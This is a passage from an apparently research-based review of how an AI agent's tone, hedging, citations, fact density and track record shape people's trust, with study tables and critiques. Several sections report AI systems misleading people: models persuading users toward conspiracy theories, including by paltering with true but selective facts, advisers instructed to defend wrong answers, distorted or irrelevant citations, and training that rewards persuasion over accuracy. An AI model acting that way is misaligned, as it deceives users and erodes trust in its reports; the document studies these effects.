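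Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still in long ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, where 0.5 is guessing. The longer text raised belief in right and wrong answers alike, so in Bayesian terms its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it should not have changed anyone's confidence.

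Most of these people lacked the knowledge to check the explanations, so their trust was not necessarily careless. Trusting a detailed explanation is sensible when the speaker is human, because people who can explain a subject in detail usually know it. The same rule is unreliable with a language model, which can produce the detail without the knowledge.

### Confident and hedged answers

Unlike length and fluency, a speaker's confidence can indicate how likely a claim is to be true. If a speaker tends to say "I'm not sure" when wrong, a careful listener should be less inclined to believe a claim that comes with those words.

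Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. The answers began with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's estimates followed the wording closely at each step. But asking a model to sound unsure can also change its reasoning. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. The long "not sure" version gave a bad reason for doubting this, which was that the carts might be moving in different directions. The bare answers avoid this problem because they gave no reasons.

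In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) added hedges to some AI answers and kept the rest of each answer the same. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided. Some participants worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either a personal one such as "I'm not sure, but" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

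| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

Personal hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. This does not establish that personal hedges work better, because the two hedged groups did not differ reliably from each other on either measure. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell more with the impersonal hedge (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with the personal hedge (from 79.5% to 73.4%, not significant).

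"I'm not sure" may make people doubt the whole system, while "It's not clear" makes them doubt only that answer, which would fit both comparisons. People who saw personal hedges were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). They were also less willing to use the system in future, scoring 2.91 out of 5 against 3.25 without hedges, whereas impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness. A company might therefore be tempted to avoid personal hedges, even though they protected users best.

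The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the search engine was wrong. Half of its answers were wrong, so anything that made people look elsewhere was likely to help. Adding random hedges to a system that is nearly always right would mostly lead people to reject good answers.

A hedge can express politeness as well as uncertainty. Andrist and colleagues describe work by Torrey on robots that give help, in which direct commands made a poor impression and phrases such as "I guess" and "maybe" softened them. If the chatbot tells the woman "maybe check with your pharmacist", she could take this as courtesy or as doubt about whether she needs to. A tester should ask users how sure they thought the agent was, since they may not read the hedge as the designer meant it.

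### Assertiveness

If hedging lowers agreement, an assertive agent might persuade more, but the evidence is mostly about how persuasive an agent seems. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play a robot that encourages an elderly patient to attend physiotherapy. The fictional patient always gave the same four replies, moving from "not in the mood" to knee pain and finally to flu. In one version, the researchers told the model beforehand to be assertive and expressive, and in others they gave it facts about the patient or about physiotherapy.

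In an online study, 27 Swiss adults read five of these dialogues and rated each of the robot's 25 messages. Messages that seemed more assertive also seemed much more persuasive. A difference of one standard deviation in perceived assertiveness went with a difference of 0.735 standard deviations in perceived persuasiveness. The equivalent standardised coefficient for expressiveness was 0.175. The personality instructions raised perceived persuasiveness through these two impressions, with no detectable effect beyond them.

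That link is probably inflated. The assertiveness scale asked whether the message was "motivating" and suitably assertive, and the persuasiveness question asked whether it would have convinced the reader. Someone who likes a message will tend to agree with all of these. The same people also gave both ratings at the same time, and nobody had to decide whether to attend anything.

The assertive, expressive version also gave different advice. When the patient mentioned knee pain, it strongly recommended an adapted session, although Vonschallen and colleagues had given it no information that physiotherapy would help the knee. Most of the other versions suggested that an adapted session might help. Instructions about tone can therefore change how strongly a model urges someone whose health is at risk, so testers need to read what the model writes as well as measure how people respond.

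An authoritative manner has had less effect in studies that measured a decision. In the charity experiment, Genç and colleagues found that it had no reliable effect on donations or on how competent the chatbot seemed. Participants rated the submissive chatbots slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points, but the difference was only borderline significant. Many people in the separate check did not recognise the submissive style, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the idea that assertiveness persuades.

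### Formal wording without extra confidence

Formality and confidence can vary independently, as four answers to the woman's question show. They are easy to confuse because formal sentences are often confident, and casual speech is full of phrases such as "I think" and "kind of".

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "These medicines are safe to take together." | "These medicines appear to be safe together, although this is not certain." |
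| Casual | "Yep, you're fine taking both." | "I think you're fine taking both, but I'm not totally sure." |

Researchers have tested confidence while holding formality roughly constant. Kim and colleagues did this by adding a few words to an otherwise identical answer, and Steyvers and colleagues came close in the part of their experiment that used bare answers. Fewer studies have tested formality on its own, and they provide less evidence about persuasion.

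*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reports an experiment in which a formal chatbot and a casual one asked people for personal information.

When a chatbot asked for their medical history, people found the formal version more competent and appropriate, but style had no direct effect on how likely they were to disclose the information. Because the chatbot was asking a question and not making a claim, its formality was largely separate from confidence, but the experiment also does not show whether formal wording makes people accept a claim.

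In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Hashemi Novin (2025) varied the formality of an agent's language and of its avatar's clothes. In one experiment, formal language had a significant positive effect on people's intention to follow advice. Hashemi Novin did not vary confidence, so the formal wording may have worked partly by sounding more confident.

The closest thing to a test of formality in robots is a second experiment by Ziadee and colleagues. In it, 32 people heard a robot speak either Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official writing, or the local dialect. The robot's knowledge and rhetorical skill mattered most when it spoke the dialect, so formal language did not strengthen these other signs of expertise, though the sample was small.

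Other experiments changed formality together with other features. The financial planner's style that Kapadia and colleagues tested differed from the forum style in structure and reasoning as well as tone, and Genç and colleagues' authoritative style combined pronouns, questions and hedges. None of these experiments varied formality and confidence independently and then measured whether people accepted a claim. The four answers in the table would allow such a test. The best style may also depend on the setting, as *Mind the Style* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier research, so a result for medicines might not hold for restaurant tips.

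### Warmth

The exercise robot that showed goodwill got people to do more wrist turns, but warmth may be less useful when people have to judge an argument. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. Each participant made a first decision, then talked with a GPT-5.4 assistant that used the same prepared arguments with everyone to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

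The assistant was either neutral or warm (praising the user's questions and adding emojis), and it either explained its points plainly or tailored them to the user's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was about 7 points smaller when the assistant was only warm or only tailored. It was about 4 points smaller when the assistant was both, though that difference could be due to chance.

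Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a task that calls for accuracy. Praise and personal references may also have looked like attempts to persuade. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and may have diluted the arguments with analogies unrelated to floods. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident, but the extra words there at least looked like reasons.

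These effects are fragile. The study could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than those it found for warmth and tailoring, and neither remained significant on its own after controlling for the answers' length and readability. Style also made no detectable difference to decisions. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

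The study's design does not support Yazan and colleagues' interpretation of these reversals, that users are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert. The assistant spoke last, answered the experts point by point and ended each reply by encouraging the user to reconsider the budget, while the experts could not respond. A human critic with the same advantages might have changed as many minds. To test deference to AI, researchers would need to swap the roles, with the AI recommending the budget and the experts arguing against it.

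Trust in an agent's competence seems to matter more than emotional trust, at least when the decision is serious. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust moved less. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) compared a supportive style with a precise one in advice on cybersecurity and public health. Trust based on competence, reliability and professionalism best predicted whether people followed the advice, and emotional trust predicted it only when the risk was low. Neither study assigned trust at random, and Yazan and colleagues measured it after the decision, so people may have reported trusting the assistant because they had already sided with it.

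### Condescension from a machine and from an expert

The same tone can have different effects depending on who seems to be speaking. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, described to The Wall Street Journal new experiments in which the chatbot was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. Condescension made the chatbot somewhat less effective when people knew it was an AI, but not when the researchers had told them they were talking to an expert.

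People may resent a tone in a machine that they would tolerate from an expert. That would fit the reactance that Saunderson and Nejat suspected in people who met their robot experimenter. But Rand gave no figures and said that the experiments were not yet written up. The claim also concerns a difference between two effects, and establishing that takes far more people than establishing either effect alone. If the claim holds, testers cannot assume that results for an agent's tone under a human label will carry over to an acknowledged AI.

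Condescension also made people less interested in talking to the supposed experts. A trial that pays people to finish the conversation could miss this effect, even though it could lead someone using a chatbot at home to close the window.

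## Testing the evidence on show: citations, statistics and references to research

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that her tablets are safe to take together and adds a link to a clinical trial. She can check the link, unlike a title or a confident tone. Even if she doesn't open it, the link suggests that the answer rests on research, which may make her trust the answer more. A citation can therefore persuade as evidence or as an expertise cue.

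### Three versions of the same answer

A tester can separate these effects by giving everyone the same answer but varying whether it comes with an accurate citation, an irrelevant one or none. In the tablet example, the accurate citation would be to a study of the two drugs taken together, while the irrelevant one might be to a study of how the sleeping tablet affects memory.

| Comparison | What it measures |
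|---|---|
| Irrelevant citation against none | How much a citation persuades just by being there |
| Accurate citation against irrelevant | How much persuasion depends on what the source contains |

If the link text doesn't reveal what the source says, the two cited versions look the same to users who never open the link, so the tester should record who opens it. But comparing users who checked with users who didn't would be misleading, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check. It is better to choose half the users at random and show them the relevant passage beside the answer.

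Trusting a citation without opening it can be reasonable. The citation is evidence for a claim if the agent cites sources more often when it is right than when it is wrong. It is uncertain how strong this evidence is in practice. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an analysis of language models that search the web, found that 30.6% of their citations distorted the source and 27.1% pointed to sources unsuited to the subject.

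### Citations that few people checked

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as small numerals, and moving the mouse over one revealed a web address. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer. Ding and colleagues call these valid citations, although they did not confirm that the pages supported the answer. Others got addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

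Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so the first citation seems to account for most of the increase.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their results support this only weakly. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain over no citations of about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so these differences are less certain than they look.

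The gap between valid and random citations is hard to explain. People could tell them apart only by moving the mouse over a numeral, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. For so few answers to lower the average by 0.27, people would have had to rate them nearly 3 points lower. But answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about half a point below cited answers in general. People who checked a random citation also did not trust later answers less. Much of the gap may therefore be due to chance differences between the groups.

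People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues see checking as a sign of distrust. But an irrelevant web address in a citation could also have reduced trust, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines, with or without references. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The gain was no smaller when the references were invented or the links broken. Li and Aral compared each person's responses to valid and invalid references, which avoids the differences between groups that complicate Ding and colleagues' result. References increased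 trust most among people with less education.

If people don't open links, a designer might show the evidence on the page itself. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence appeared this way, for example under a dropdown button. But more engagement may not change how much people rely on a model. The interface in *PaperTrail* (2026) splits an answer about academic papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. People trusted the language model less after using this interface than after using ordinary citations, but they relied on the model just as much. The interface's developers suggest that a lack of time and mental effort may stop people from acting on their doubts.

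### What users vote for

These experiments measured trust in single answers, whereas *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which of two answers people prefer. Visitors to the study's website asked a question, received answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for the better one. In seven weeks, the site collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from users in 136 countries.

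Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests, much like a chess rating. They added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations. With one feature, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + β × d)),

where d is the difference between the answers on that feature, put on a standard scale. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. If β is 0, the feature makes no difference to the prediction.

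Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.21 for the number of citations. The researchers then used a language model to check about 800 conversations, classifying each cited page as supporting the claim attached to it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on the standard scale (not one citation ahead) would win 57.2% of the time if the lead was in supporting citations and 56.7% if it was in irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant association with winning.

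The simplest explanation is that voters noticed the citations but did not check them. But the researchers stress that this analysis is correlational. They counted claims with citations attached, so an answer with more irrelevant citations also made more claims, and voters may have liked the extra information. Some of the "irrelevant" pages also covered a related subject or supported a slightly different claim. A controlled test would add irrelevant citations to an answer without changing its text.

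The type of source mattered too. Answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better with voters, while those citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for recent news.

### When the voters are researchers

Expert voters showed a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 votes from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions, and 169 from a smaller collection called ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

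diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. An answer that cites five papers once each has a diversity of 2.32. So does one that cites the same five papers three times each, but it has 15 citations instead of 5.

The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer was one standard deviation further ahead on each feature.

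| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

The experts in Hou and colleagues' study preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall, whereas Search Arena's users preferred more citations. The results may differ partly because Search Arena's count of cited sources combines quantity with variety, which the experts also liked. The voters and questions were different too. The experts had access to the cited sources and were judging scientific answers, in which they may find repeated citations distracting.

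The penalty for mismatches shows that experts noticed when sources were missing from the reference list or listed but never cited, but a reader can find these faults without opening a source. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results can't show whether experts would have rejected the irrelevant citations that Search Arena's users accepted.

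### What training on votes could reward

Developers use votes like these to train language models. They often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. If a reward model learned the pattern in Search Arena, an irrelevant citation would raise an answer's score almost as much as a supporting one. Since irrelevant sources are easier to find, the language model could learn to add more citations without making them more relevant.

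This is an inference, because neither team trained a model on the votes and then examined its citations. But the problem could arise even if the votes don't prove that citations cause preferences. Hou and colleagues point out that a model that judges answers can learn to rely on features that merely accompany good ones. Training on the researchers' votes might have the opposite effect and encourage fewer, more varied citations.

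Developers also use language models as judges in place of people. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges by altering the reference lists of answers but not their text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles linked to the wrong pages, reduced preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges could not open the pages, so they were more sensitive to whether a reference looked right than to whether it linked to the right page.

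### A robot that mentions research

An agent can also appeal to research without giving the listener anything to check. Langedijk and Fischer (2025), in *Appeals to Expertise Make Robots Persuasive in Human-Robot Healthcare Interaction*, tested this with professional carers for the elderly. In a laboratory exercise about preventing dehydration, a robot encouraged the carers to drink water, either by referring to research or by appealing to their own expertise. The researchers measured how much the carers drank.

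Both messages influenced drinking, and the appeal to the carers' own expertise had a significant effect, but only a direct comparison could show whether it worked better than the reference to research. An agent can still appeal to expertise without claiming any of its own. Carers already know that dehydration is dangerous, so they learn little from a mention of research, but a reminder of their own knowledge gives them a reason to act on it. Drinking water is a measure of compliance, and the carers may have believed the robot's message before it spoke.

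### Packing a conversation with facts

Agents also display evidence by stating many facts, with or without sources. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) reports three experiments on this with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, each time using a strategy chosen at random from eight.

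Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. The result for facts and evidence fits Teigen and colleagues' report that people generally found statistics more persuasive than a personal story.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight strategies, its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the experiments, they estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

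Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to supply facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. That works out to roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the instruction, and at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate without it. Because accurate claims increased too, the drop in the percentage of claims that were accurate does not by itself show that the errors persuaded anyone.

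Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that inaccurate claims did not themselves increase persuasion. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones was not associated with greater persuasion. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to reveal much about the effect of falsehoods.

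The same experiments show that training for persuasion can reduce accuracy. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then had open-source language models write at least 12 replies at a time and send the one with the highest score. Persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about a seventh of the gain in persuasion, so the reward model must also have been selecting for something else.

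A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited the amount of information directly. An AI that normally wrote 294 words per reply had to keep to about 50 and take as long as a human would. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than elite debaters whom the researchers had coached. The coached debaters had raised their number of claims by 1.6 per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point was not significant. At 0.30 points per claim, we would expect the extra claims to add only 0.5 points, which this experiment could not have detected.

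These effects may be smaller outside experiments. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may rarely sit through long, fact-heavy conversations in ordinary life.

### Accurate facts and false beliefs

If people respond to the quantity of facts and can't judge their quality, an agent should be as persuasive when it argues for a false claim as for a true one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it, making about 40 factual claims per conversation. The first experiment used the model without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction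 to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, with the accuracy score of the model's claims, also out of 100, in brackets.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 (70) | −12.1 (79) |
| Standard | +11.9 (77) | −12.9 (89) |
| Told to be accurate | +4.8 (90) | −11.2 (91) |

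In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy as when it argued against it, although its claims were less accurate when it argued for it. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment). Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracies by more than half but left its power to argue against them almost unchanged.

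Part of this reduction came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of conversations, it failed to promote the theory, often because it started to argue for it and then talked itself out of it while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The published averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the rest, or roughly two-thirds of the rise with the standard version. (Costello and colleagues call this a 67% reduction, but their averages fit a reduction to 67%.)

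The instruction therefore helped, but an agent can still mislead with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory can mention that a government once ran secret experiments and leave out that they had nothing to do with the case. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the conspiracy raised belief in it by 8.2 to 13.4 points, depending on the experiment. A listener who checked each claim would find few errors, because the agent misleads by leaving out relevant facts.

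### Reasons or a display of expertise

A message packed with facts could persuade because each fact is a reason to accept the conclusion. It could also persuade by making the speaker seem like an expert, in which case the listener might hardly consider what the facts imply.

Experiments so far haven't shown whether citations and statistics persuade by giving listeners reasons or by making the agent seem expert. Limiting an agent to short replies removes both reasons and signs of expertise. Testing false claims doesn't separate the two either, because a listener who believes an invented statistic may still treat it as a reason. Costello and colleagues found that restricting the model to accurate claims weakened its case for conspiracies, which suggests that content matters. But the restriction also changed which arguments the model made and sometimes which side it took.

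The corrections also don't show whether the model's claims or its apparent knowledge persuaded people. After the model had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. People may have changed their minds because they had accepted the claims as reasons and then learned that those claims were false, or because the model's knowledge had impressed them and they then learned that it had deceived them.

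A better test would vary the number of facts separately from their relevance. In the tablet example, every user would read the same five facts supporting the claim that the drugs are safe to take together, such as how the body breaks each one down. One group would read only those five. A second would also read 15 more supporting facts, and a third would instead read 15 additional facts that are true and equally technical but irrelevant to safety, such as when chemists first made each drug.

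| Version | If facts persuade as reasons | If facts persuade as a display of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supporting facts | Baseline | Baseline |
| 5 supporting, 15 irrelevant | About the same as the baseline | Above the baseline |
| 20 supporting | Above the baseline | Above the baseline, by about as much as with irrelevant facts |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case irrelevant facts would help, but less than supporting ones. At 0.30 points per claim, 15 extra facts would add 4.5 points. With a standard deviation of 27 and a correlation of 0.8 between ratings before and after, detecting that difference takes about 200 people per version. Detecting a smaller difference between the two longer versions would take more people.

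Irrelevant facts might also bore or confuse people, which could hide any gain from seeming expert. The tester could therefore end with a second question, in which the agent recommends an unrelated medicine without giving reasons. Facts about the first two drugs are no evidence for this recommendation, so if users who read the longer versions accept it more often, the facts must have made the agent seem more expert.

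## Checking whether trust follows accuracy

If a title or a long list of facts makes an agent seem more expert, the harm depends on whether the agent deserves the extra trust. Someone who defers to an agent that is nearly always right will usually do well. A tester therefore needs to measure calibration, which is how closely people's trust in an agent matches how often it is right.

An agent's accuracy varies by task, and not always in the way users expect. For instance, people may assume that a language model is good at mathematics simply because it is a computer program, as Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) note in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. A particular model may indeed be good at mathematics, but users can only learn this from a test of its mathematics, not from an expert title. A good result on that test would not show that the model also knows which medicines are safe together.

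### When it pays to defer

To measure calibration, Bo and colleagues have people answer a question, read a language model's advice and answer again. They look at the cases in which the advice differs from the first answer, and calculate

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means people follow the advice equally often whether it is good or bad. For the Indian health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study, the ratio in clear cases was 10 with the Health Department chatbot (90% against 9%) and 0.8 with the friend version (75% against 90%).

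A higher ratio does not always mean better decisions. Suppose a user and the tablet chatbot disagree about a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot is right in a share *a* of such cases. Then

share of right final answers = a × good advice followed + (1 − a) × (1 − bad advice followed).

| Good and bad advice followed | Ratio | Right answers if the chatbot is right half the time | Right answers if it is right nine times in ten |
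|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 80% and 40% | 2 | 70% | 78% |
| 60% and 20% | 3 | 70% | 62% |
| 80% and 20% | 4 | 80% | 80% |

A warning that moved users from the second row to the third would raise the ratio from 2 to 3, but it would not improve decisions with the weaker chatbot and would make decisions with the better one much worse. Users of the better chatbot would do best to always follow its advice. A tester should therefore report how often people follow good advice, how often they follow bad advice, and how accurate the agent is on the task.

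The company testing its pharmacist introduction would need to include some wrong answers under both labels and correct them afterwards. If the pharmacist label raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, people trust the agent more but are no better at telling when it is right.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth the same size. Participants did no better than guessing.

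Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. The adviser defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

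In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure but never learned the correct answers. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, respectively.

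The third experiment assigned feedback at random to 420 students. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often students switched answers.

| Format | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
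|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% is not significant, so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser. But without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked nearly half of the students out of an answer they were 95% sure of.

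These students resisted some of the adviser's false claims but did not become warier of the adviser itself. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser and the person being advised already agreed, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the model far more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively.

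Jones and colleagues called both the human and the AI advisers "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked with the model guessed that it was an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, often without understanding it, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can out-argue a layperson on science puzzles, but not that people would trust a model over a doctor.

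### Authority from a record

In the third experiment, 67% of the students gave up a correct answer because they relied on an adviser who was wrong. This may look like successful calibration, since the adviser had the better record. Their choice was understandable, because they had just seen the adviser get four out of four questions right while they got only two, a result the researchers had arranged by their choice of questions. Confidence was also a poor guide on these puzzles, as 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

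The 61% in the first experiment is clearer evidence of over-trust. About 40% of people would have switched by chance. The students had also seen the adviser fail four times, and when there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong effectively reveals the right one.

A record is better grounds for authority than a title because it consists of the agent's own answers. It also seems to work without rapport. With feedback, a perfect record made even one-line hints more persuasive, and conversation did not reliably increase its effect. But a record is evidence only about similar questions, and only while the agent's aims stay the same. A chatbot that has been right about side effects for months could use that trust to sell an unsuitable tablet. A record also doesn't show why an agent was wrong. The always-wrong adviser had followed instructions to mislead students, but those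 who had met it thought it about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have followed such instructions (5.9).

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained, which is a little too strong. In the fourth experiment, the model won 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any record. This may help explain why expert labels seem to add little to an AI's influence, since there is little room for it to grow. But the first and last conversations aren't directly comparable, because the model was defending a right answer in most of the first ones and only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of right and wrong answers, a perfect record raised the model's success rate from 74% to 90%, although another version of the analysis left the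 gain uncertain.

The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and nobody earned anything for a correct answer. The questions also favored the adviser, because few people can check a claim about billiard balls as easily as one about their own job. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, they estimated that a right answer had almost no advantage over a wrong one among people who were 50% confident in their own view, but an advantage of 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident. Five short conversations in one sitting are also weak evidence of how people would respond over months of use.

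### Inaccurate medical advice

Most people cannot check the answer to a medical question. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions from a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the model's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, and every participant judged ten answers.

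In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Rating | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

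Shekar and colleagues stress that people rated inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers. Comparing accurate with inaccurate AI answers is a better test of whether trust follows accuracy, and those ratings differed by only 0.20 points for trustworthiness and 0.15 for following the advice.

The grading may make the over-trust look worse than it was. An answer could count as inaccurate even if no doctor called it wrong, for example if three said "maybe" and one said "yes". The doctors also knew they were grading an AI. Six other doctors, who graded the AI's and the human doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, so they had little reason to look closely.

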